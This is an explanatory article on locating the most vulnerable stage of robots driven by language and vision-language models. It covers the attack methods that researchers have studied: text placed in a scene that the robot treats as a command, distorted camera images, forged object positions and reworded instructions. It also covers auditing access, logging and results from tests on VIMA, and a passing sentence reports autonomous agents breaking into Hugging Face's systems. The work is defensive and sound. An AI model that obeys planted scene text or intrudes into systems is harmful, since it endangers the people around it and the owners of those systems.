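# Finding the weakest part of a robot controlled by language and vision-language models

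## How these robots turn an instruction into movement, and what "most vulnerable" can mean

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language. They interpret an instruction with either a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text and generates text. Other software, or another neural network, turns the interpretation into motor commands. The whole process from instruction and sensor data to movement is the robot's pipeline. Each step in it, such as perception, planning or action, is a stage, whether or not it runs as a separate program.

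Language models made robots more flexible but also opened them to a new kind of interference. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that an attacker may not need to touch a motor or its controller, because altering information the model relies on can be enough. Someone protecting such a robot would therefore want to know which stage is weakest, which depends on how the builders divided the work between models and on what "weakest" means.

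### One instruction through a modular robot

A robot arm at a table with coloured blocks and bowls might be told to "put the red block in the purple bowl". In a modular robot, each stage of turning that instruction into movement is a separate program. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described a robot of this type, and *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) came with an open-source version of nearly the same tabletop setup.

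A camera photographs the scene. An object detector, a network that finds named things in an image, lists the objects and their positions. The language model receives the instruction, the object names and a few worked examples, and writes a short program. Here the program needs only one line, a call to a function that puts one object on another. That function belongs to the skill library, the set of movements the builders prepared in advance. The function calculates where to grip and let go, a controller moves the joints along the resulting path, and the camera then takes another picture.

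Liu and colleagues give each stage of this loop a letter. Without the time indices, the order is

$$(u, m, o) \to s \to h \to p \to a \to r \to x$$

In the table, the letters that change over time carry an index: $t$ is the current step and $t+1$ the next one.

| Letter | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | the user's task | "put the red block in the purple bowl" |
| $m_t$ | history, long-term memory and retrieved information | the worked examples and earlier instructions |
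| $o_t$ | raw observation | the camera image |
| $s_t$ | structured state of the world | the list of objects with their positions |
| $h_t$ | internal reasoning | the language model's activations while it writes |
| $p_t$ | high-level plan | move the red block to the purple bowl |
| $a_t$ | executable action | the call to the pick-and-place function |
| $r_{t+1}$ | state of the robot after acting | joint angles, gripper open or closed |
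| $x_{t+1}$ | state of the physical surroundings | the block in the bowl, or on the floor |

The new surroundings produce the next observation, $o_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again. In *Code as Policies*, the program is both the plan and the action.

A person can read nearly everything here except $h_t$, but that does not make the robot safe. Before running a program, Liang and colleagues check it for import statements and a few other risky commands, and a program that moves the wrong block would pass that check. The standing instructions to the code-writing model in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) also warn that a robot that fails to locate an object can grasp the wrong one without reporting an error. But anyone who keeps a log of $s_t$ can go back and find the wrong entry.

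### A planner above a learned policy

A skill library is limited to the skills people have put into it. Many newer robots replace it with a learned policy, a network that computes the next action from what the robot currently observes. This policy is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps images and an instruction directly to robot actions. In a hierarchical system, a VLM breaks the task into steps for the VLA to carry out.

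In Google DeepMind's robots, for example, a VLM called Gemini Robotics ER 2 monitors the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while the VLA converts vision and language into motor control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Developers declare the VLA as a tool that the planner can call (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Google released a newer VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a humanoid with this division of labour picked and packed car parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

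Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, put the whole family into one formula:

$$\pi(a \mid o_{\le t}, I) = \int \pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o_t, l)\;\pi_{\text{VLM}}(l \mid \mathbf{o}, I)\,dl$$

$I$ is the user's instruction, $l$ is the short command that the planner issues ("pick up the red block"), $\mathbf{o}$ is the stored and processed record of past observations, and $a$ is the action. The VLM proposes a command, and the VLA acts on it repeatedly until a stopping rule returns control to the VLM. The stopping rule can be a timer or a classifier that detects whether the step has succeeded.

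The command $l$ is plain language, so an auditor can read the plan as it happens. But the current camera image $o_t$ goes to both the planner and the VLA, so a misleading image can affect the movement without leaving any trace in the plan.

Researchers can measure how much the plan steers the robot. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, built a hierarchy in which a planner writes waypoints for a lower network, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper state and a duration. They then erased the target position while holding the images, the instruction and the random noise in the action generator fixed. This changed the actions only 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise alone did. On a simulated set of long tabletop tasks, erasing the targets did not lower the success rate. The lower network received the images and the instruction directly and had learned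 to act without the targets, although it did respond to the durations. After Xie and colleagues fed the target into every layer of that network and trained it against this shortcut, erasing the targets lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points.

This evidence comes from one system, which its builders adapted for the experiment and whose plans were coordinates. A verbal subtask may well have more influence on the arm's movement when it is the only language the lower policy receives, as in *τ0-VLA* (2026). Still, a readable plan is evidence only of what was planned, and whether the arm follows it needs a separate test.

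### One model from image to action

A VLA can also run alone. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A vision encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language backbone, usually an existing LLM, combines those numbers with the words of the instruction. An action head turns the result into motor commands. Some action heads emit actions one token at a time, as a chatbot emits words. Others compute continuous values in one step, or use flow matching, which starts from random noise and reshapes it into a movement. Many VLAs output a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from a single observation of the scene.

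In the red block example, the model takes in the image and the sentence and outputs a series of arm movements. It need not write out the object list $s_t$ or the plan $p_t$ as text. If the arm heads for the blue block, we can't tell from the log whether the model mistook the colour, misread the sentence or aimed badly.

Splitting the model in two does not necessarily let people read what passes between the parts. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hierarchical systems, whose planners pass on subtasks, keypoints or programs, from dual-system VLAs, in which a VLM backbone passes internal representations to a separate action head, called an action expert. Those representations are numbers that no one can read directly.

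Some VLAs write text before they move. Gemini Robotics 1.5, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025), can write out its reasoning in ordinary language, including which sweater goes in which bin. Such text is not necessarily faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the process by which the model chose its action. Liu and colleagues want future VLAs to be designed to expose more information, such as their uncertainty or an estimate of the safety cost. They argue that otherwise nearly all enforcement depends on limits applied to the finished movement.

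### Models that predict video as well as actions

A world action model (WAM) predicts future video frames together with the robot's actions. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes the video as showing the behaviour the model anticipates, and the actions as meant to produce that behaviour. This is attractive to an auditor, who could see whether the model predicts that the red block will land in the purple bowl or the wrong one before the arm moves.

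Whether there is anything to watch depends on the design. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, distinguish four:

- Imagine-then-execute systems generate a video first, and a separate model works out the actions that would produce it. The video is open to inspection, and errors in it can carry over into the actions.
- Feature-conditioned systems stop before the video is complete and pass the video model's internal features to the action model. Zhang and colleagues note that this hides whether the policy uses real information about the future or only features that happen to correlate with the task.
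- Joint systems generate video and actions together in one model.
- Auxiliary systems predict video only during training. The builders can then remove that branch, and the running robot outputs actions alone.

While controlling a robot, an auxiliary WAM is about as opaque as a plain VLA, but builders have a practical reason to choose that design because generating video takes time. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the team behind one such model, Fast-WAM, compared predicting video during training with predicting it while acting, and found that training accounted for most of the gain. If this holds for other models, builders will have little performance reason to keep the video that people could inspect. DreamZero and LingBot-VA still predict video while they control the robot, according to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026).

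### Where an attack enters, how it travels and what it does

In all these robots, the same wrong movement can have quite different causes, so the movement is a poor guide to the weak spot. Liu and colleagues therefore describe an attack by four things, $\langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$. $B_0$ is the entry point, where the attacker first makes the system's information untrustworthy. $M$ is the technique. $P$ is the propagation path, the later stages that the corrupted information passes through, and $E$ is the final effect.

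Their example is text that someone has placed in the robot's surroundings. The camera works and the robot reads the words correctly, but the model treats them as a command, although they are only part of the scene and did not come from the user. The entry point is the environment. The text then passes through perception into the plan and the action, and the effect is whatever the arm does. Calling this an attack on the arm, or even on the camera, would lead people to fix the wrong part.

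If the attacker distorts the image itself, with light or a printed pattern that confuses the encoder, the entry point is the sensor, and the defense is more robust perception. The printed text requires a rule about whose words may count as instructions, because a sharper camera would only make the text easier to read. An attacker can also forge the object positions in $s_t$ without issuing a command. The planner then follows the user's instruction exactly but still produces a wrong plan.

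The scheme is easiest to apply when each stage can be observed separately. In a VLA that maps images to actions in one network, $s_t$, $h_t$ and $p_t$ may never appear separately, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of attacks on such models involves judgement.

### Four meanings of "most vulnerable"

The "most vulnerable" component can mean the one an attacker can reach most easily, the one where a given disturbance reduces performance the most, the one through which most of the damage passes, or the one where a repair would help most. These can be four different components.

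Suppose the modular robot described at the beginning completes 90 of 100 tasks. Then somebody leaves a card on the table with text that names a different bowl, and the robot completes only 40.

Perception is the easiest stage to reach, because anyone who can walk past the table can change what the camera sees. Attacking the other stages requires access to the robot's software.

*Loss for a given disturbance.* The engineers take the card away and, one stage at a time, replace one output in fifty with a wrong one. The detector, the planner and the skill library each produce only a handful of outputs per task, so disturbing any one of them reduces successes by just two to four. The controller issues hundreds of commands per task, so nearly every task contains several wrong ones, and successes fall from 90 to 55. By this measure the controller is weakest, but the result depends heavily on the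 choice of disturbance. With one wrong output per task, the controller might correct itself a moment later, while one wrong plan would spoil the whole attempt.

The "most vulnerable" part can mean the one that *carries the most damage*. To find it, the engineers put the card back on the table and replace the planner's output with a correct plan from an oracle, a trusted source of the right answer. Successes rise from 40 to 80, so 40 of the 50 lost tasks were lost through the plan. The other ten fail because the card hides the rim of the bowl, and the detector sends a wrong position straight to the skill library. Every movement passes through the skill library and the controller, so the informative comparison is between the paths leading to them, and the planner's path carries most of the damage.

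Under the *repair* measure, the most vulnerable part is the one where a fix recovers the most tasks. A working robot has no oracle for its plans, so engineers have to test fixes they can install. A better detector recovers no tasks, because the old one read the card correctly. Stricter instructions to the planner recover 10. A check in the skill library that rejects any destination the user did not name and triggers replanning recovers 30. The skill library is therefore the best place for a repair, though it did not rank first on any other measure.

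Published results usually provide evidence about vulnerability in one of these senses and little about the others. The number of papers that attack a stage doesn't show how vulnerable it is in any of these senses because, as Liu and colleagues caution, it measures where researchers have looked.

Hu and colleagues provide evidence on which repairs help, though they studied ordinary failures with no attacker. They changed one component of a hierarchical robot at a time. Letting the planner reason before answering improved results on every type of task, but using a larger planner made little difference. A larger VLA helped a good deal. A smaller VLA given extra training in the test simulator did worst, probably because the training had weakened its ability to follow instructions. Text descriptions of the scene built from the objects' outlines also helped, while a longer record of past steps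 hardly mattered. Even advice that names a component, such as "improve the planner", is therefore too coarse, because the result depends on which change is made.

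## Why proprietary models make a robot hard to audit

Engineers can test or repair a stage of a robot's control system only if they have access to it, but in many robots a language model on another company's servers interprets the instructions. *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the field's open problems. It says that a major reason these robots are vulnerable is their "black-box or/and uninterpretable components", such as ChatGPT, and that researchers must therefore identify the most vulnerable component.

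This argument mixes the claim that a closed model makes a robot weaker with the claim that it makes the robot's weakness harder to find. If a closed model makes the robot weaker, the builder should replace a closed planner with an open one. If it only makes the weakness harder to find, an open planner could be just as easy to fool, and the builder needs better records and more access rather than a different model.

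### Does opacity cause the weakness?

Wu and colleagues attacked VIMA, a robot model with published weights, rather than ChatGPT. Reworded instructions and slightly altered images were enough to lower VIMA's success rate, and secrecy can't explain that result.

Publishing a model's weights can help an attacker. Anyone who has them can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel of an image to push the model towards a mistake. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on open models. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives only partial protection.

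A closed component can also make a robot safer. When Wu and colleagues put a GPT-based agent in front of VIMA to restore the original wording of altered instructions, the robot completed 86 to 92% of its tasks, compared with 98% with unaltered instructions.

A model is closed if its provider won't let others look inside, but even an open model can be uninterpretable, meaning that people can't understand it when they do look. VIMA, for example, is open, though its weights are numbers that no one can understand just by reading them. The attacks on it show that open models can be weak too. They don't show whether robots would be harder to fool if people understood their models. Testing that would take an interpretable model of similar ability.

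Opacity may also make a weakness last longer. According to Casper and colleagues, developers who rely on black-box testing fix a model mainly by training it on the inputs it failed on, which can leave the underlying fault in place. A builder who uses another company's model as the robot's planner often can't do this training.

The claim that opacity hides the weak spot holds up better. Suppose the robot from the previous section, with a card on the table that names a different bowl, uses a remote planner, and the planner's reply names the wrong bowl. The model may have misread the user's sentence or treated the card as an instruction. A filter on the provider's servers may have removed part of the request, or the provider may have changed the model overnight. Each fault needs a different repair, but the reply looks the same in all four cases.

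### What an auditor can do at each level of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Outsiders often get nothing more, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this access is at the developer's discretion. The auditor can photograph the table with and without the card, send each picture a hundred times, vary the wording and position of the text, and count how often the model picks the wrong bowl. These tests can prove that a failure exists and estimate how common it is in the tested conditions, but they can't rule a failure out, because there are too many possible images to try.

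Token probabilities add a little more. Before a language model chooses its next word or word fragment, it computes a probability for every candidate. Suppose the planner names the purple bowl whether or not the card is there, but the card lowers the probability of "purple" from 0.99 to 0.55. The output hasn't changed, yet the auditor can see that the robot came close to failing. Probabilities also help auditors search for inputs that do fail, because they show which changes bring the model closer to an error. Many providers withhold them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them on request. (An endpoint is the address to which a customer's software sends its requests.)

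White-box access means the auditor can read and change weights, activations and gradients. To find which internal values make the planner choose the wrong bowl, the auditor can use activation patching, which copies values from a run without the card into a run with it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can bring out behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

White-box access also helps auditors show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests can only produce examples of the chatbot doing or not doing this. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

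An auditor can learn from training data and documentation whether the training images included written notes and what the developer's own tests found. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It can't replace testing the model, because the same training data can produce many different models, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They also describe access to a system's "skeleton", meaning its components and the connections between them without the weights, and consider it perhaps the most interpretable view. An auditor looking for a robot's weakest stage needs this information first.

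### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers trained into a model) and jailbreaks. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the fault. Auditors also can't study the parts of a black box separately, which is the objection that matters most for a robot.

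Cen and Alur are more favourable to black-box access and call it the minimum an audit needs. A model's outputs are direct evidence about the system that people will use, whereas its training data, training methods or architecture alone can't establish how it will behave. Black-box tests don't require the developer to reveal trade secrets. Auditors can run them before deployment and on situations that haven't happened yet, and can keep the same tests when the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

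Casper and colleagues agree with Cen and Alur that querying a model is useful but not always sufficient. Whether it is sufficient depends largely on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor should test the whole robot from the outside to measure how often it uses the wrong bowl, but has to see what passes between the stages to find out which one is responsible.

Cen later helped to measure how much access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. The value of access depended on the task:

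- Some networks estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and larger networks helped much more than a view of the classifier's insides.
- Others had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the final prediction they did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction and to the hidden layers improved the results.
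- A third set looked for lies by language models. The measure was the probability that the detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance. Detectors with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, and those with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Both resources together gave 0.98. With full access and the most data, however, scores averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data but only 0.67 on other kinds.

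Goyal and colleagues did not test robots, but their first two tasks roughly correspond to problems in auditing one. A robot's failure rate is an average over its outputs, so running more trials may be a good substitute for access. Checking whether the planner's reply came from the image the robot sent is closer to the substitution task, where extra queries alone did not help.

### When the planner runs on someone else's servers

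If the model runs remotely, an auditor may also be testing a different model from the one that the robot used last week. Providers often offer "pinned" endpoints to signal that the model will not change, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, they may still change the underlying software and hardware, or modify the model to block a new jailbreak. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a provider may also quietly serve a compressed or fine-tuned variant. Their test compares the endpoint's answers with those of an authentic copy on the auditor's own computer. This suits open-weight models, but the builder of a robot with a closed planner has no such copy.

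Auditors can still detect some changes. When token probabilities are available, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect a single step of fine-tuning. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text. It finds inputs for which even a tiny change in the model noticeably changes the mix of answers, then compares the answers over time, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best black-box method. An alarm from either method shows that something has changed, but not whether the robot has become less safe. A lack of alarms doesn't prove that nothing has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that uses eight queries to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, but it also cites an evaluation that found software-only tests unreliable for detecting subtle substitutions.

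Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what a replay may depend on, including the random seed, the inference settings and any documents that the system retrieved. One replay is therefore weak evidence. If a planner names the wrong bowl in 5% of runs, an engineer needs 59 independent repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, since $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$. If someone saved the original request, the engineer can send it to the planner 59 times, which is faster than resetting the table for each run.

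The planner's written reasoning might show whether it used the card, but the builder may not receive that reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes black-box access as only sometimes including a model's chain of thought. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, the developer page for the planner in Google's robots, lists "thinking" as a supported capability, but a builder can't tell from the listing alone whether the model returns its reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all. Even the full reasoning may not accurately reflect how the planner reached its decision.

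The provider may also run filters that check requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the customer. Casper and colleagues note that a black-box auditor can't test such filters separately from the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe hidden routing, in which the provider's system sends requests to different models without telling the customer. If a plan is missing a step, the builder may not know whether the model left it out, a filter removed it or another model wrote the plan.

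These problems are worst after an accident. The provider may have updated or retired the model before anyone investigates, so investigators cannot rerun the version involved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version and settings that produced it. In their invented example, a financial assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product. The provider, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs and reaches a finding with medium confidence. A regulator has only outputs from a model that has since changed and reaches a weak conclusion.

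After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers, Goyal and colleagues, carried out the only external investigation. They report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. No robot was involved, but a robot builder that pays to use another company's model as its planner would likewise depend on that company's cooperation for an audit.

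### What Google discloses about its robot models

The model card in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images, video and audio, returns text, and builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The card describes the training data only as the Gemini 3.5 datasets and additional ones for "various embodied reasoning tasks", and it refers readers to the Flash card for the architecture and known limitations. Customers use the model through Google's servers, and the developer page lists only preview versions. Google tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

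Google's smaller VLA runs on the robot itself, so it does not depend on a remote server. Only selected testers can use the model. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), it outputs robot actions as numbers and was trained on images, text, and robot sensor and action data. The model card recommends pairing such a VLA with a reasoning model for higher-level safety, and with separate controllers and hardware protections at lower levels.

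The newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs in the cloud and is available only to partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. The same article covers attempts to induce a robot to do something dangerous, for which Google reported a 98.8% safety rate for a system using its Gemini 4 Argon model, while Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 73.5% on the company's benchmark. Because the gap is so large, an auditor needs to know which model the robot was running.

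### Readable interfaces and what to log

A robot with a closed planner can still be easier to audit than one with an open-weight VLA, because the builder can save each written plan and compare it with the instruction, the camera image and what the arm did next. A VLA that writes no plan leaves no such record, even though the auditor can inspect all its weights.

Readable interfaces help auditors find the faulty stage, and open weights help them find the fault inside it. The interfaces have to cover the movement as well as the plan, because Xie and colleagues' robot could largely ignore the positions in its plan.

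For any of this to work, the builder has to save the data at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the complete prompt, as the model received it, usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. Their advice concerns AI systems in general. Applied to the robots described here, it suggests these records:

| Interface | What to save | What an investigator can then check |
|---|---|---|
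| User to robot | Exact words, speaker, time | Whether the command came from the user |
| Camera to perception | Raw image, time, camera settings | Whether something in the scene or sensor was misleading |
| Perception to planner | Objects, positions, confidence | Whether the detector made the mistake |
| Request to planner | Full prompt, images as sent, retrieved memory, settings, model name | What the planner received, and whether the error recurs |
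| Reply from planner | Full reply, any reasoning or probabilities, reported version, refusals and errors | Whether the plan was already wrong on arrival |
| Planner to skill library or VLA | Command, start time, reason for stopping | Whether the right command reached the next stage |
| Skill library or VLA to controller | Actions, the image behind them, random seed, fingerprint of the weights or code | Whether the movement matched the command |
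| Controller to motors | Commanded and measured positions, forces, safety stops | Whether the arm moved as commanded |

All these records need timestamps from the same clock, or an investigator can't match a plan to the image it was based on. The builder should also send the planner a fixed set of test requests at regular intervals and keep the replies. After an accident, comparing those replies may show whether the planner had changed. The logs may include pictures of people and their homes, so the builder has to limit who can see the logs.

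### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun single out five of its articles. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically, and Articles 18 and 19 cover keeping documentation and logs. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident, and Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident. The Act doesn't define anything like model version attestation.

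These duties take effect in stages and, as of December 2026, do not yet bind the makers of such robots. The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2027 as the date for high-risk AI in products such as machinery, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires machines to log the safety software versions uploaded after sale and to keep each record for five years after the upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep that data available for a year. A planner that only chooses between bowls may fall outside these rules if it performs no safety function, even though its choices determine where the arm goes.

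None of these provisions lets a robot builder inspect a provider's weights. Article 25 of the AI Act comes closest, requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. How much of a rented planner a builder can inspect therefore depends largely on the contract.

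## Changing one input at a time

An auditor who has only black-box access can still look for a robot's weak point. The auditor runs the robot on a set of tasks, runs it again with one input disturbed and everything else unchanged, and compares the success rates. If $S$ is the success rate with normal inputs and $S_j$ the rate with input $j$ disturbed, the loss is

$$L_j = S - S_j$$

With the blocks and bowls, the auditor might reword the command to "put the crimson cube in the violet dish", then go back to the original command and dim the lights. The blocks should start in the same positions each time, or an easy arrangement could look like an effect of the wording.

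The input with the largest loss is the most vulnerable only if vulnerability means the loss caused by a given disturbance. Even by that definition, an early experiment shows that the result can depend on which disturbances the auditor tries.

### The experiment on VIMA

Wu and colleagues, who called for researchers to find the most vulnerable component, ran this kind of test on VIMA. VIMA is much older than today's VLAs, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

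The paper has appeared under three titles, and its headline figures don't always measure the same thing. *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Xian and colleagues, 2024) covered three robot systems and reported average losses of 21.2% for altered instructions and 30.2% for altered perception. *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* has the most detailed tables, all for VIMA. The latest version, *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (March 2025), adds Instruct2Act, a system in which GPT-4-Turbo writes a program for the robot. Its reported losses of 22.2% and 14.6% are for VIMA and Instruct2Act, rather than for instructions and images.

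Wu and colleagues define the attacker's goal as finding a small change to the instruction that makes the correct actions as unlikely as possible:

$$I_{\text{altered}} = \arg\min_{I' \in \Omega_I} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P(a_t \mid s_t, m_t, I'; \theta^*)$$

$$\Omega_I = \{I' : d(I', I) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $I$ is the original instruction and $I'$ is an altered one. $P$ is the probability that the model, with trained weights $\theta^*$, gives to the correct action $a_t$, given the state $s_t$ and history $m_t$. The function $d$ measures the distance between $I$ and $I'$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. Without that limit, an attacker could give the robot a different command.

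The experiments did not solve this problem directly. Wu and colleagues tried a fixed list of changes and counted failures, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. They used four simulated tasks:

- *Visual Manipulation*: put a named object into a named container.
- *Scene Understanding*: find objects by a texture shown in a picture, and put them into a container of a given colour.
- *Sweep without Exceeding*: sweep a given number of objects into an area without crossing a line.
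- *Pick in order then Restore*: move an object through several containers in order, then return it to where it started.

Each change was tested on 150 scenarios of each task. A language model rewrote the instructions in four ways: a simple paraphrase, a very long paraphrase, new words for colours and patterns, and new words for objects. A simple paraphrase, for example, turned "red swirl block" into "crimson swirling block". Nine other changes affected the images.

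### Three image changes decide the ranking

Without any disturbance, VIMA completed 85.4% of its attempts, averaged over the four tasks. The table gives the average drop in success rate from each change, calculated from the rates Wu and colleagues published.

| What changed | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Instruction** | |
| Simple paraphrase | 15.0 |
| Very long paraphrase | 20.7 |
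| New words for colours and patterns | 20.3 |
| New words for objects | 21.3 |
| **Image** | |
| Blur | 2.4 |
| Random noise | 8.4 |
| Filtering | 7.4 |
| Shift sideways or up and down | 10.9 |
| Rotation by at most 2 degrees | 68.5 |
| Slight cropping | 67.5 |
| Slight distortion of perspective | 68.5 |
| False object in the colour image | 4.7 |
| False object in the segmentation map | 24.2 |

The ranking of perception and language depends on whether rotation, cropping and distortion are counted among the image changes. The nine image changes lowered scores by 29.1 points on average and the instruction changes by 19.3, which makes perception look weaker. Rotation, cropping and distortion account for most of the image loss, and without them the image average is 9.6 points and language looks weaker. The ranking reverses on three of the four tasks, but on two of these, Scene Understanding and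 Sweep without Exceeding, language is then weaker by only about one point, which could easily be chance. On the fourth task, Pick in order then Restore, language was already weaker with all nine image changes included, as rephrasing lowered scores by 37.0 points on average and the image changes by 31.2.

There is no good reason to ignore the three most damaging changes, but the average depends on how many mild and severe changes the researchers included. Adding three more image changes as mild as the blur would have lowered the image average from 29.1 to 22.4 points without making VIMA any more robust.

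Perception is clearly weaker in the worst case, which is what an attacker would look for. The most damaging image changes lowered the success rate over three times as much as the most damaging rephrasing. Wu and colleagues also tried a simple rule for selecting changes that were both disruptive and hard to notice. With this rule, VIMA completed 56% of its attempts when the instructions were changed and 6.5% when the images were changed.

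The ranking also depends on how familiar the objects are. Wu and colleagues repeated Visual Manipulation with objects and textures that were absent from VIMA's training. The loss from image changes stayed almost the same, at 33 points, but the loss from rephrasing rose from 30 to 46. Language was therefore the weaker input, even when the image changes included rotation, cropping and distortion.

### A false object in two places

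The table lists two kinds of false object, which had very different effects. A segmentation map records which object each pixel of an image belongs to. Marking a rectangle in that map as a random object lowered the score by 24.2 points, while painting a white rectangle onto the colour image lowered it by 4.7. The average of the two is 14.4 points, although the paper's text gives 8.5 for the category.

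VIMA received a correct segmentation map from the simulator, and the blur, noise and filtering affected only the colour image. This may be why they reduced its performance so little. Most real robots have to find the boundaries between objects themselves, so VIMA's results are weak evidence of how well those robots would perform with a blurred camera. In the 2025 version, the same image-quality changes lowered VIMA's score by 6.0 points and Instruct2Act's by 17.4, even though Instruct2Act completed only 27.8% of its attempts before the changes.

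Even without any disturbance, Instruct2Act completed only 3.4% of its attempts at the Pick in order then Restore task, so no attack could lower its success rate there by more than 3.4 percentage points. A small drop on this task therefore doesn't show that the system is robust.

The 2025 version also reclassifies false objects from a perception problem to a mismatch between text and image. Wu and colleagues report that perception changes lowered VIMA's performance by 29.9 points and Instruct2Act's by 21.5, but their table gives about 16.6 for Instruct2Act. By the lower figure, perception changes still hurt Instruct2Act the most, but only by two points more than changes to the wording of actions.

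### Two degrees and one adjective have no common unit

There is no known way to compare the size of a text change, such as an unusual adjective, with the size of an image change, such as a rotation. Comparing the losses they cause therefore assumes that the changes were equally large.

Wu and colleagues tried to show that their changes were small by scoring how similar the inputs were before and after. For images they used SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. SSIM is a poor guide to how much a change matters to this robot. In Visual Manipulation, random noise lowered the similarity to 0.055, yet VIMA still completed 98% of its tasks. Similarity was much higher after rotation, at 0.882, but VIMA completed only 13.3% of its tasks.

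GPT-4-Turbo scored how similar the rephrased instructions were to the originals. For new object words in Visual Manipulation, the score was 0.093 in the 2024 version and 0.993 in the 2025 version, though the success rate was 66.7% in both. Presumably the researchers changed what they asked GPT-4-Turbo to judge. The limit $\varepsilon$ in their formula means little if the same rephrasing can score as almost unrelated to the original under one scoring method and almost identical under another.

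A builder who cares about ordinary failures can avoid this problem by multiplying each disturbance's effect by how often it happens. Suppose someone knocks the camera in one of every 200 tasks, which lowers the success rate on those tasks by 60 points, and people use unusual wording in one of every five, which lowers it by 25 points. Across all tasks, the knocks lower the success rate by 0.3 points and the unusual wording lowers it by 5. This calculation doesn't help against an attacker, who can choose to knock the camera every time.

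### A failure after rotation may not be a failure to recognise

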